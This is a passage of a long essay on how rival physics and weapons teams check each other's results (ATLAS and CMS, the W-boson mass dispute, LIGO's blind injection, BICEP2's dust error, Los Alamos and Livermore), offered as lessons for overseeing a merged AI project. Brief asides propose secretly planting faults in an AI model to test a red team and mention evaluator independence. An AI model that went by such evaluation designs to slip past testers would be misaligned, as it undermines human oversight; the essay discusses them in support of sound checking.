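ATLAS and CMS each grew out of a merger of two competing proposals. ATLAS, for example, formed in 1992 from proposals called ASCOT and EAGLE, according to the magazine CERN Courier. The two resulting teams stayed separate and chose different technology for almost every major part.

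| Feature | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | A thin magnet around the tracker, and very large ones outside for muons | One powerful magnet that also encloses the energy detectors |
| Tracker, which follows charged particles | Silicon near the beam, then thin gas-filled tubes that record many points per track | Silicon throughout, with fewer but more precise points |
| Detector for photons and electrons | Liquid argon | Lead tungstate crystals |
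| Expected error on a 62.5 GeV photon | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Expected error on a 100 GeV hadron (a particle made of quarks) | 6% | 11% |

The last two rows are calculated from design figures in the lecture slides of Delmastro (2017), in *Experimental Particle Physics*. The percentage error has one part that falls in proportion to 1/√E, where E is the energy in GeV, and one that stays constant. The total is the square root of the sum of their squares. For photons in CMS, the two parts are 3%/√E and 0.5%. When a Higgs boson at rest decays into two photons, each has an energy of 62.5 GeV, so the first part is 0.38% and the total error is 0.63%.

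CMS measures photons better and ATLAS measures hadrons better, so a quirk of one detector is unlikely to reappear in the other. Junk and Lyons say this is why physicists prefer two different detectors to two copies. Using different technologies also means that if a new one fails, the other collaboration will still have a working experiment.

Differences in design can leave a result without a check. D0 could reverse its magnets, which let it cancel out a false signal in one measurement, and it found a 3.9-sigma departure from theory. CDF could not reverse its magnets, and physicists have neither confirmed the finding nor withdrawn it.

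The teams also write their own software. ATLAS reconstructs its collisions with the Athena framework, and CMS uses CMSSW. Most of their physicists belong to only one collaboration. Belgian physicists joined CMS and Dutch physicists joined ATLAS, while larger countries have groups in both. Grannis and Montgomery think the greatest benefit of a second experiment may be having two separate groups work on the same analysis problems, more important even than the differences in hardware.

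### How the teams keep their results apart

Each collaboration keeps a result confidential until it has approved a preliminary version for release. Junk and Lyons describe the procedure at CDF, which they consider typical. The physicists who did the analysis present it to a working group, answer its questions, and present it again. A committee of colleagues who did not take part then reviews the draft paper, and the whole collaboration can comment on it. Members who still disagree can take their names off the paper.

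Each large collaboration also has its own committee of statistics experts. A joint committee could draw on more expertise, but physicists suspect that a rival might advise them to report larger uncertainties than necessary, making their result look less reliable. Junk and Lyons say this fear alone is enough to prevent joint committees. Rivals often review each other's papers for journals, because by then the result is usually public.

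Secrecy between the teams also keeps their results useful as checks on each other. A physicist who knows a rival's answer may stop looking for errors once their own answer matches it. Junk and Lyons cite a study that found that repeated measurements of the same quantities tended to follow earlier values. That pattern may come partly from sources of error the experiments shared and partly from a wish to agree. To keep their own hopes from biasing the result, teams also use blind analysis, which hides the result from the analysts until they have settled on a method.

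Unlike an AI company's private scaling experiments, a physics collaboration's results stay secret only until they are ready, and physicists usually publish even the searches that find nothing.

### What the two experiments share

ATLAS and CMS use the same beams, so neither can check the collider against a different machine. They also use many of the same simulation programs. POWHEG calculates the proton collisions, Pythia simulates the resulting spray of particles, and Geant4 simulates how those particles pass through the detector. Both rely on published models of how quarks and gluons, the particles inside a proton, share its momentum. They compare their results with predictions from the same theory, the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and all the forces between them except gravity.

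A mistake in a shared program or proton model could mislead both teams. Amoroso, Andari and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*, tested several proton models against other collider data and found that they generally fitted poorly. CT18 fitted best because its stated uncertainties were larger. CMS later used a version of CT18 to measure the W-boson mass, and ATLAS used the CT18 family to refine its earlier measurement.

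*Status of the W boson mass*, a review from 2025, suggests how much the two teams may have in common. To average their measurements of one particle's mass, *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) assumes a correlation of 0.7 to 0.9 between the systematic errors of ATLAS and CMS, meaning errors that more data will not remove. If two teams each have an error of s, and their errors have correlation r, the error of their average is

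s × √((1 + r)/2).

If each experiment has an error of s = 10 MeV, averaging their results reduces the error to 7.1 MeV when the two errors are unrelated, but only to 9.5 MeV when their correlation is r = 0.8.

That correlation covers only the sources of error the teams have identified and estimated. It leaves out programming mistakes in one team's software, which the other team would be unlikely to repeat. A second experiment can therefore reveal a mistake even when it adds little precision.

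### The Higgs boson in 2012

Physicists had been looking for decades for the Higgs boson, the last missing particle of the Standard Model. In December 2011 ATLAS and CMS both reported small excesses at about 125 GeV. AAPT, the American physics teachers' association, puts each at around 2 sigma, which is too little to be of real interest, though it was notable that both appeared at the same mass.

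In July 2012 both teams announced the discovery of a new particle. ATLAS gave its mass as 126.0 GeV, at 5.9 sigma, in *Observation of a new particle* (2012). CMS gave 125.3 GeV, at 5.0 sigma, in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012). CMS had expected 5.8 sigma for a Higgs boson of that mass. Particle physicists normally require 5 sigma for a discovery, a level that chance alone would produce less than once in three million tries.

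The two teams' first values for the Higgs boson's mass differ by 0.7 GeV. Each had a total error of about 0.6 GeV, so the error on the difference is about 0.85 GeV and the values agree within 1 sigma. The CMS Collaboration's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?* gives a refined value of 125.065 GeV, with an error of 0.088 GeV. ATLAS's first value was above this by about 1.6 times its own error, which is unremarkable.

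Each team had enough evidence to claim the discovery alone, although CMS only just did. A high sigma means that chance, together with the errors a team has allowed for, is an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a fault nobody has thought of. Having two detectors that measured photons differently made such a fault much less likely. Shared simulations were also less of a worry than usual, because in the two-photon analysis both teams estimated the background from their own data on either side of the bump.

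### The bump near 750 GeV

In December 2015 the two teams again reported an excess at the same mass. Each had found slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. No known particle could explain the excess, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what it might be.

The teams' 2016 papers gave two figures for each excess. The "local" figure measures how unlikely the bump is at that particular mass, and the "global" figure allows for the many other masses at which a bump could have appeared.

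| Experiment | Local | Global | Odds of a bump that large somewhere in the search, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9 sigma | 2.1 sigma | About 1 in 56 |
| CMS | 3.4 sigma | 1.6 sigma | About 1 in 18 |

Neither bump was remarkable by itself, but people took them seriously because they appeared at about the same mass. Two chance bumps would usually appear at different masses.

In 2016 the collider produced about four times as much data as in 2015, which settled the matter. The significance of a real signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a particle that gave ATLAS 3.9 sigma in 2015 should have given it nearly 8 in the new data alone. By August, eight months after the bump appeared, neither team had found a significant excess in the new data.

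The result the two teams agreed on was a statistical fluctuation. Such a coincidence is rare in any one pair of searches, but each team runs many searches, and nobody writes papers about the pairs that don't coincide. Junk and Lyons similarly note that the global figure depends on how widely one looks. A student might count only the places where a bump could appear in one analysis, while the head of a research group has reason to count every analysis the group runs.

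More data would have shown that the bump was a fluctuation even with only one detector. The second detector made the bump more convincing for a while, but neither team claimed a discovery, because both kept to the 5-sigma rule.

Agreement between experiments has misled physicists more seriously than this. In 2003 four experiments reported evidence of a five-quark particle called the Theta-plus, at 4 to 5 sigma. Six more supported them over the next couple of years, and some of the physicists won national prizes. Larger studies then found no sign of the particle, including one that continued an original experiment with the same beam energy and much more data. Junk and Lyons list poor background estimates and bad luck among the likely causes, and suspect that some teams chose which data to keep while they could see the result. After the first reports, everyone also knew which mass to look at,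 so the ten results were probably less independent than they seemed.

### The W boson that weighed too much

The W boson carries the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The Standard Model predicts its mass from other measurements, and a different value could mean that unknown heavy particles exist. In April 2022 the CDF team, still analysing Tevatron data more than ten years after the collider closed, reported a mass of 80,433.5 MeV, with an error of 9.4 MeV. This was less than 0.1% above the prediction. Kotwal, who presented the result for the team, described it as more precise than all earlier measurements combined.

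The prediction is now 80,357 MeV, with an error of 6 MeV. The measurement, which has an error of 9.4 MeV, differs from it by 76.5 MeV. The two errors combine to √(9.4² + 6²) = 11.2 MeV, so the difference is very large, at 6.9 sigma.

Physicists cannot weigh a W boson directly because it decays at once. Instead, they study the decays that produce a neutrino, which escapes unseen, and either an electron or a muon (a heavier relative of the electron). A magnetic field bends the muon's path, and physicists calculate its momentum from the amount of bending. The muon's sideways momentum tends to peak near half the W's mass, or about 40 GeV, so they simulate that peak for many possible masses to find which one fits the data best. An error of 0.1% in the momentum therefore produces an error of about 0.1% in the mass, which is as large as the whole discrepancy.

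ATLAS had already published a value of 80,370 MeV for the W boson's mass, and in 2024 it refined its analysis of the same collisions. CMS announced its first measurement that September, after nearly a decade of work. The table uses the values collected in *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026).

| Source | W boson mass (MeV) | Error (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction | 80,357 | 6 |
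| LEP, CERN's earlier collider | 80,376 | 33 |
| D0 | 80,383 | 23 |
| LHCb, a smaller experiment at the LHC | 80,354 | 32 |
| ATLAS | 80,366.5 | 15.9 |
| CMS | 80,360.2 | 9.9 |
| CDF | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |

The CMS measurement mattered most because it was nearly as precise as CDF's. The two values are 5.4 sigma apart if their uncertainties are unrelated. ATLAS's uncertainty was too large to settle the question, as the physicist Matt Strassler noted on his blog.

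CMS also tested its method on a particle whose mass physicists already knew. The Z boson can decay into two muons, both visible to the detector. The team ignored one muon, as if it were an undetected neutrino, and measured the Z's mass the way it planned to measure the W's. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) reports a result 6 MeV below the accepted value, well within the test's uncertainty of 14 MeV.

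### Why nobody has explained the gap

New physics is an unlikely explanation, since an undiscovered particle that shifted CDF's result would normally shift everyone else's too. *Sensitivity of W-boson measurements to low-mass right-handed neutrinos* (2025) considers a possible exception, in which the W boson sometimes decays into an unknown type of neutrino. At the LHC, that would change the difference between the measured masses of positive and negative W bosons. The differences ATLAS and CMS measured are incompatible with an effect strong enough to explain CDF's value.

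Different theoretical assumptions could also explain the disagreement, since CDF fitted its data with an older simulation program and proton model. Amoroso and colleagues, a working group with members from the rival experiments, adjusted the measurements to a common set of assumptions, and CDF still stood 3.6 sigma from the average of the others. According to *Status of the W boson mass*, these assumptions increase CDF's error from 9 to 16 MeV, which reduces its distance from theory from about 7 sigma to 4.6. The anomaly therefore remains, though its size depends partly on how uncertain the proton models are.

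CDF may have made a mistake in its measurement. Critics have concentrated on its claim to know the momentum scale to 25 parts per million. To explain the gap alone, an error in that scale would have to be almost 40 times larger than the claimed uncertainty, and it would also shift CDF's measurement of the Z boson mass by nearly 90 MeV. *The precision measurement of the W boson mass* (2024) reports that CDF's Z measurement agreed with the accepted value. In 2025 Kotwal used muons from cosmic rays to look for hidden distortions in CDF's tracker, and the test supported the claimed accuracy, but he belongs to CDF, so this was an internal check.

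The difference between CDF's earlier and later data is harder to explain. In 2012 the team published a measurement of the W boson mass from the first quarter of the data. With later improvements, that quarter gives 80,400.5 MeV, so the other three quarters must average very roughly 80,445 MeV. *Status of the W boson mass* puts the chance of such a mismatch at a few percent and traces it mainly to the muon data. It calls for new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data.

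The LHC experiments could also share an error. They rely mainly on the momentum of the muon or electron and use related simulation programs and trackers with a lot of silicon, while CDF measured its tracks with a gas-filled wire chamber. *Status of the W boson mass* also raises the question of whether CMS was right to let its own data narrow some of the theoretical uncertainties. But D0 and LEP don't share most of these methods, and their values are also lower than CDF's. Each is only about 2 sigma from CDF's value, which is too imprecise to settle the matter alone.

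Epoch AI could point DeepMind to a specific fault in its scaling formula, but CMS could show only that its own answer differed from CDF's. CMS had no access to CDF's data or software, and the CDF detector cannot take new data because its collider has closed. D0 ran until 2011, but its published measurements of the W use data only up to 2008.

### What physicists have said since

When CMS announced its W boson mass measurement in 2024, Fermilab described the mystery as put "to rest" in the headline of *New results from the CMS experiment*, although Fermilab had also hosted CDF. CERN's *CMS Achieves LHC's Most Precise W boson Mass Measurement Yet* more cautiously suggested that the discrepancy might come from experimental or methodological differences.

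CDF has not withdrawn its result. Its spokesperson, David Toback, said in CERN Courier's *CDF addresses W-mass doubt* (2025) that physicists should take the measurement seriously despite its disagreement with both theory and the LHC. In Dumé's *New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions* (2026), Christoph Paus of CMS said the mystery was fading, and his colleague Kenneth Long called the CMS result "a huge relief".

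In May 2026 the joint working group added the new ATLAS and CMS results to its comparison of W boson mass measurements. Grünewald and colleagues report that the probability of all the measurements being compatible fell from 0.5% in 2023 to 0.06%, but is 96.9% without the CDF measurement. The official world average, 80,362.5 MeV, therefore excludes CDF, and later work such as *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (2026) uses that average.

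This is a sensible working decision about which result to trust, but it does not explain why the results differ. Grannis and Montgomery wondered in 2023 whether CDF was wrong, or whether earlier teams had been following one another's values until CDF got the right one. CMS's result makes the second possibility much less likely, particularly because the team hid its answer from itself until it had settled its method.

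Dumé reports that ATLAS, CMS and LHCb are now working together on measurements of this kind. *Status of the W boson mass* recommends that experiments agree on consistency tests and publish enough detail for others to combine their results. That should make future disagreements easier to explain. But if the teams also adopt the same methods, they will be more likely to make the same mistakes.

### When a second detector is worth the money

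ATLAS and CMS each cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs in materials, while the collider they share cost several billion. The collider can supply both detectors with collisions at the full rate, so the second detector barely reduces the data the first collects. Labour probably costs more than materials, since each experiment needs thousands of physicists for decades, and some of them repeat work that physicists on the other experiment are doing.

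Supporting two teams would be less economical in AI than at the collider. Two teams in a merged project could share a data centre, but each would get only part of its computing power, so training a second model independently would slow the first.

Physicists do not always build two competing experiments. Before the 1980s, an experiment added little to the cost of an accelerator, so laboratories could run several and let them compete. As detectors became more expensive, laboratories still usually paid for a second one, but Belle II in Japan has no direct competitor. Neither does LHCb in its speciality, though ATLAS and CMS can check some of its results.

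In 2022 an expert panel chose a design for the first detector at the Electron-Ion Collider, which is under construction at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and looked favourably on a second. The available funds could barely cover one, so the project deferred the second in the hope that delay would bring both money and better technology. Grannis and Montgomery want the two to run at the same time for much of the collider's life, even if one starts later. Without that overlap, one detector may close before another can check its results. CDF had been shut for 13 years by the time another experiment could match the precision of its measurement of the W boson's mass.

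## LIGO and BICEP2: physics teams that had to check themselves

At CERN, the ATLAS and CMS teams could check each other because each had its own detector. Two other physics teams had no such partner when they needed one. One worked on LIGO, an American observatory that detects gravitational waves (ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes). That team tested itself by hiding a false signal in its own data, and its first real discovery, in 2015, has held up. The other team used BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole. Its results passed the team's own tests, and in March 2014 the team announced a signal from the first moments of the universe, but much of that signal came from dust in our galaxy.

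### Hiding the answer from the people who calculate it

A team without a rival can still use blind analysis, as the CERN teams do, by settling its method before it sees the result. According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, physicists tend to stop looking for bugs once a result agrees with accepted theory or with a rival's result.

Analysts can hide the result from themselves by having a computer add a secret number to it, which they remove only when they have finished. They can also hide the part of the data where the signal would appear. Dunnington, an early user of the idea, did it without a computer when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on an angle in his apparatus, and *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* reports that he did not measure that angle accurately until he was ready to publish.

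Sometimes an outsider has to suggest a blind analysis. The physicist Luis Alvarez did so after noticing that a group claiming to have found free quarks, which normally exist only inside larger particles, was correcting its raw data and choosing which runs to accept. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the group published no further results on free quarks.

Blinding does not correct for a faulty instrument or a wrong theory, because either will produce the same wrong answer whether or not the analysts can see the result.

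### How LIGO separates waves from noise

LIGO has two detectors 3,000 kilometres apart, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each uses lasers to compare the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms, which a passing gravitational wave changes by far less than the width of a proton. Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, was about four times less sensitive than LIGO in September 2010, and its team analysed its data jointly with LIGO's, so no rival could have contradicted the two teams with equally good data.

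Ground vibrations, electrical faults and other disturbances constantly produce false signals. LIGO therefore looks for signals that appear at both sites within about 10 milliseconds, the time a wave could take to travel between them. To find out how often noise produces such matches by chance, analysts shift one detector's record by several seconds and search again. No wave takes seconds to travel between the sites, so every match in the shifted data is a coincidence. Weinstein explains in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (2017) that analysts also tune their programs on the shifted data before looking at the real matches, a form of blind analysis.

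Strict blinding can go wrong too. In 2003 an event passed a threshold that LIGO's analysts had fixed in advance. It was the noise of a propeller plane over Hanford, audible on the site's microphones, which coincided with a small fluctuation at Livingston. Private planes may not fly there, so nobody had written a rule to discard such noise, but the pilot was lost. Purists about blinding wanted to keep the event in the statistics, and the people who had built the detectors thought that was crazy. Weinstein concedes that LIGO's later searches are not truly blind, because staff keep discovering new kinds of noise after they have seen the candidates.

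### The false signal of September 2010

The LIGO and Virgo teams agreed in advance to a test called a blind injection. A few chosen members could choose whether to secretly add false signals to the data, and would seal the details in an envelope until the analysis was over. On 16 September 2010 they moved the detectors' mirrors as a passing gravitational wave would.

Scientists on duty noticed the signal within about a minute. They nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, and asked astronomers to look for a flash of light there. Everyone knew it might be a test, but they treated it as real.

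*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team estimated how often noise alone would produce a candidate at least that strong. They shifted four months of data by every possible multiple of five seconds, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. It contained five coincidences at least as strong as the candidate, or one every 40,000 years. The candidate could have turned up in any of six categories, so they divided by six and got about one in 7,000 years.

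Even this needed a judgement that no rule could settle. All five coincidences paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with a burst of noise at Livingston, and none remained when the data from around the candidate was removed. If the signal was real, those five did not belong in an estimate of noise. But leaving them out meant assuming it was real, so the team reported the more cautious figure, which included them.

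The collaborations wrote a paper announcing "evidence for the direct detection of gravitational waves", and a separate committee rechecked the work. The members then voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, at a meeting in California, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was false.

### What the injection could and could not test

The exercise tested the whole route from a signal to a finished paper. Weinstein says the collaboration agreed for the first time on what evidence a discovery would need. He also thinks the possibility of a fake gave even the analysts who badly wanted a discovery a reason to doubt this one. O'Shaughnessy, in *Big Dig*, adds that the exercise was the first realistic trial of the programs that estimate a source's properties.

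The exercise also exposed faults. According to LIGO, the analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged, but the envelope described a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky. Within hours they traced both discrepancies to the people who had made the fake signal, who had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign for one detector. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier exercise in which a filter for seismic noise rejected a false signal that would otherwise have looked interesting.

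LIGO's separate analysis programs gave different results for the Big Dog. Hayama (2011) reports that, in a general search for bursts of any shape, noise would produce an event like it about once every 3.3 years, too often to meet the search's threshold of once every eight years. The search that found it compared the data with a library of predicted waves, called templates. A team using only the general search would have missed the signal.

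The false signal and the templates both came from calculations based on Einstein's theory of gravity. If real collisions produced quite different waves, LIGO could have found every fake and still missed the real ones. The software error illustrates the danger, since an outdated model was enough to make a neutron star look like a black hole. The analysts caught that mistake only because somebody had written down the right answer, which nobody can do for a real signal.

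The injection also could not test the assumption that noise at the two sites is unrelated. Shifting the data in time measures accidental coincidences, but it misaligns the traces of any disturbance that reaches both sites at nearly the same time, so the estimate omits such disturbances. A merged AI developer could copy the exercise by secretly planting faults in a model for its red team to find. That would test whether the red team catches the faults the planters thought of, but the planters would probably share many of the red team's assumptions.

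### Outsiders and the first real detection

When a strong signal arrived on 14 September 2015, some members assumed it was another test. But LIGO had not set up a blind injection team for its improved detectors, and when staff checked the injection records, they found nothing. Weinstein recalls that they also considered sabotage by a former employee, but could not work out how anyone would have hidden the evidence.

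A fast search that assumed little about the shape of the wave flagged the event first. Two other programs, PyCBC and GstLAL, then found it by comparing the data with about 250,000 templates. Their algorithms differ, so a bug in one was unlikely to appear in the other. But they used the same templates, and all three searches used data from the same detectors.

LIGO made its data public, which let people outside the collaboration test its members' assumptions. *Possible associated signal with GW150914 in the LIGO data* (2016) looked for a second signal with the same 6.9-millisecond delay between the sites as GW150914. The most serious criticism came from the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. In *On the time lags of the LIGO signals* (2017), Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues subtracted the predicted wave from both sites' records, which should have left only unrelated noise. They found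 that the remaining data were correlated, most strongly at the same delay as the wave, and concluded that LIGO had not clearly separated signal from noise.

LIGO and Virgo published a detailed reply two years later, *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019). When they subtracted the best-fitting wave, they found no significant correlation in the remaining data, and independent analyses agreed. The leftover data in a figure from the discovery paper did show a correlation of about 3 sigma over the shortest interval they tried, because the subtraction for that figure was imperfect. Any remnant of the wave would have the same delay between detectors as the wave. The Copenhagen group had found a real flaw in a published figure, but it did not invalidate the detection.

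Outsiders make mistakes as well. Another group reported 2.9-sigma evidence of "echoes" after the 2015 signal, which might have meant that black holes differ from what Einstein's theory predicts. Weinstein objected that the group had estimated the noise from only 32 seconds of data, and that similar ringing is common in LIGO's noise.

A better check came from different instruments. In August 2017 LIGO and Virgo recorded two neutron stars colliding, and about two seconds later satellites detected a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky. The satellites shared no detectors or templates with LIGO.

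### The signal BICEP2 found

BICEP2 observed the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, from 2010 to 2012. Many cosmologists think that the universe expanded enormously in its first fraction of a second, in a process called inflation. This expansion should have produced gravitational waves, which would have left faint swirls, called B-modes, in the polarisation of that light (the direction in which it vibrates). Cosmologists express the strength of these waves as r, the ratio of their strength to that of the ripples in density that later grew into galaxies.

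Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, reported an r of 0.20 and ruled out zero at 7 sigma, before allowing for dust. To look for faults in the telescope, they split the data into halves in 14 ways, such as by early and late observations, or by whether the Moon was above the horizon. They made a map from each half and subtracted one from the other. This cancels any pattern in the sky, which appears in both halves, and leaves any fault that affects only one. The B-modes passed every test.

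The tests were good evidence that the pattern was in the sky, but dust in our galaxy also emits polarised microwaves. BICEP2's predecessor, BICEP1, and its successor, the Keck Array, had also found an excess in the same patch, but they would have detected the same dust.

BICEP2 observed only at 150 GHz. Dust gets much brighter at higher frequencies and the background light does not, so comparing frequencies can tell them apart. BICEP1 had some data at 100 GHz, but they were too noisy to disfavour dust by more than 1.7 sigma.

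For the rest, the team relied on models, most of which assumed that about 5% of the dust's light was polarised. In one model, r after subtracting dust was about 0.20 − 13p², where p is the polarised fraction. If p is 5%, r falls only to 0.17. If p is 12 or 13%, r falls to about zero, and no public measurement ruled out a fraction that high.

### How outsiders and Planck traced the signal to dust

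The European satellite Planck had mapped the whole sky at several frequencies. According to the New York Times' *Study Confirms Criticism of Big Bang Finding* (2014), the BICEP2 team had asked for Planck's data on its patch of sky, but suspected instrument problems had made the data unavailable. The team instead took some numbers from a slide in a Planck presentation. Science News' *Dustup emerges over gravitational waves discovery* reported that in May the physicist Raphael Flauger suggested the team had misread the slide. *BICEP2 News* quotes the explanation that the map on the slide covered all foreground light, not only dust. Unpolarised light from other sources would have made the dust look less polarised than it was.

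Outsiders could recalculate r because the BICEP2 team had released its measurements. That same month, *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* (2014) combined those measurements with Planck's results and found that the data favoured no gravitational waves, with r below 0.11. Before the BICEP2 paper appeared in a journal in June, the team added a note that dust might well be stronger than in any of its models.

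Planck's temperature measurements had already limited r to less than 0.11 under standard assumptions. Ade and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that their result conflicted with this limit, but they thought their evidence disfavoured dust as the explanation for their signal, and they discussed changes to the cosmological model that might resolve the conflict. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had similarly found explanations for the oddities in their scaling laws.

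The two teams then pooled their data. BICEP2 and the Keck Array had by far the deepest maps of the patch. Planck's maps were about 20 times noisier there, but they included 353 GHz, where dust is about 25 times brighter than at 150 GHz. Let G be the strength of the gravitational-wave pattern and D the strength of the dust pattern, both measured as power at 150 GHz. Each comparison between maps gives a different mixture of G and D.

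| Maps compared | Expected power |
|---|---|
| 150 GHz with itself | G + D |
| 150 GHz with 353 GHz | G + 25D |
| 353 GHz with itself | G + 625D |

BICEP2 alone could measure only G + D. Splitting the data, rewriting the software or hiding the answer from the analysts would have given a more reliable value for the sum, but could not have separated G from D. The second row makes this possible, because subtracting 4% of G + 25D from G + D cancels the dust and leaves 0.96G.

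*A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) used all three comparisons and more. It detected dust at 5.1 sigma and found no significant evidence of gravitational waves. Its best estimate of r was 0.048, with an upper limit of 0.12 at 95% confidence. Outsiders had taken about two months to raise a convincing doubt, and the rival's data settled it in less than a year.

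### Whether one team can now do both jobs

Once the BICEP team knew which measurement it lacked, it was able to supply much of the missing check itself. It added detectors at 95 and 220 GHz, and the team's own data then gave r below 0.063 without Planck's maps, according to *BICEP2 / Keck Array x* (2018). *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025) gives the best limit from the team's later work as 0.036.

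The South Pole Telescope, a separate instrument, has since found about as much foreground light in the same patch of sky as the BICEP team did. *Constraints on Inflationary Gravitational Waves with Two Years of SPT-3G Data* (2025) only limits r to below 0.25, so it is a useful check on the dust but a weak test for inflationary gravitational waves, which nobody had detected by the end of 2025.

The teams may still share an error about dust. In 2015, changing the assumed relation between the dust's brightness and frequency moved the best estimate of r between 0.02 and 0.07. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have Sufficient Knowledge of the Galactic Foreground Emission*, found that most estimates assume a single kind of dust along each line of sight, which is too simple for our galaxy. They recommend observing at still more frequencies.

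## Los Alamos and Livermore: two weapons laboratories in one state programme

The LIGO and BICEP teams could settle doubts about a result by collecting more data, but Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, lost their most decisive way of checking their work in 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear test explosions. The federal government owns both laboratories, pays for their work and keeps much of it secret. Some proposals for a merged AI project take the wartime Manhattan Project as their model, but the state programme that grew out of it has had two rival design laboratories for most of its history. In 1995 the government considered moving the design work to one of them and decided against it.

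### Why the government founded a rival in 1952

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 1952 the government opened a second design laboratory in Livermore, California, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others felt that Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the founders also wanted competition and a lower risk of groupthink. They told Livermore to pursue different designs from those of Los Alamos. Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, and it began to succeed in 1955.

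The two staffs did not much like each other. Washington Monthly recounts that Los Alamos scientists considered Livermore radical and potentially dangerous, while Livermore scientists found Los Alamos stodgy and afraid of risk. But their different attitudes were useful for checking each other's work.

The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, but they reviewed each other's work only occasionally, because a test explosion showed whether a design worked. The United States carried out 1,032 such tests between 1945 and 1992. In one case, Livermore had already begun testing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb when researchers at Los Alamos showed that it was not feasible.

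A third laboratory, Sandia, is responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts. It can still test most of these parts, so it depends less on other people's reviews.

### The 1995 proposal to move Livermore's design work

After testing ended, the country had less need for two teams of designers because it no longer wanted new warheads. But a second opinion became more valuable, since nobody could now expose a mistake by exploding a weapon.

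In February 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, reported on the future of the Energy Department's laboratories. According to Physics Today's *Galvin Panel Suggests Rescuing Labs from DOE Mismanagement and Excesses* (1995), the group thought Livermore had the most redundancy of any of them. Livermore had designed only four of the eleven types of warhead in the arsenal. AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995) notes that the task force did not propose closing any particular laboratory. Under its proposal, Livermore would transfer its nuclear materials work and direct support for existing weapons to Los Alamos over about five years, but keep enough expertise for work such as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

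The task force agreed that the ageing weapons needed independent assessment. In its national security chapter, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, it wanted Livermore to provide this "for several years while alternative approaches to peer review are developed". It believed there were many ways to arrange such reviews, and that the need for them did not by itself justify two design laboratories.

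Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary at first favoured the plan but changed her mind. Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards* (1995) reports that she found it would save just under $50 million a year, about 5% of Livermore's 1994 budget of $965 million. The Defense Department also objected. O'Leary called it "our major customer" and said it was not comfortable without a review function independent of Los Alamos, according to AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995).

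A University of California panel recommended keeping all three laboratories for about ten years, because the science of vouching for weapons without testing them was not yet well developed. The argument was sensible, but the university was an interested party. It had managed both Los Alamos and Livermore since their early days, according to its Academic Senate.

On 25 September Clinton (1995), in *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories*, called the "continued vitality of all three" laboratories essential. Six weeks earlier he had decided to seek a treaty banning all nuclear tests, relying partly on assurances from the laboratories' directors that they could maintain the weapons without testing. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said the decision on the laboratories had "more to do with politics" than with science or defence. He had a point, since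 Clinton needed the directors' support for a test ban and so had a reason not to shrink their laboratories. Galvin called the decision a "judgment call".

The task force was probably right that designing new weapons no longer required two laboratories. Its plan to use Livermore's reviewers for a few years and then find a replacement was weaker, because reviewers gradually lose the skill that makes their reviews useful once they stop doing the work they review. Twenty years later, the National Academies' committee recommended that both laboratories keep independent design capabilities so that they could review each other.

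The Defense Department's objection mattered because the department would have to rely on the weapons and did not run the laboratories. A merged AI project would be more likely to keep a second team if an equally powerful customer refused to accept the first team's claims on trust.

### How the annual assessment works

In 1995 Clinton also ordered an annual assessment of every type of weapon, and Congress later wrote it into law. *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the process. Each cycle takes about 14 months and produces seven kinds of report. Laboratory staff write a technical report on each type of weapon. Each laboratory's director then gives a personal judgement on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and whether resolving a problem requires a nuclear test. The military commander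 responsible for the weapons writes a separate assessment, advised by a panel of mostly retired experts.

The secretaries of energy and defence must send these reports to the president unaltered, though they may add comments, and the president forwards them to Congress. METR had much weaker protection when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The laboratories check one another in several ways, which differ mainly in how much work the checkers can do for themselves.

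| Check | Who does it | What the checkers can do | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Experts from all three laboratories | Question staff and challenge the technical reports | Director of the laboratory under review |
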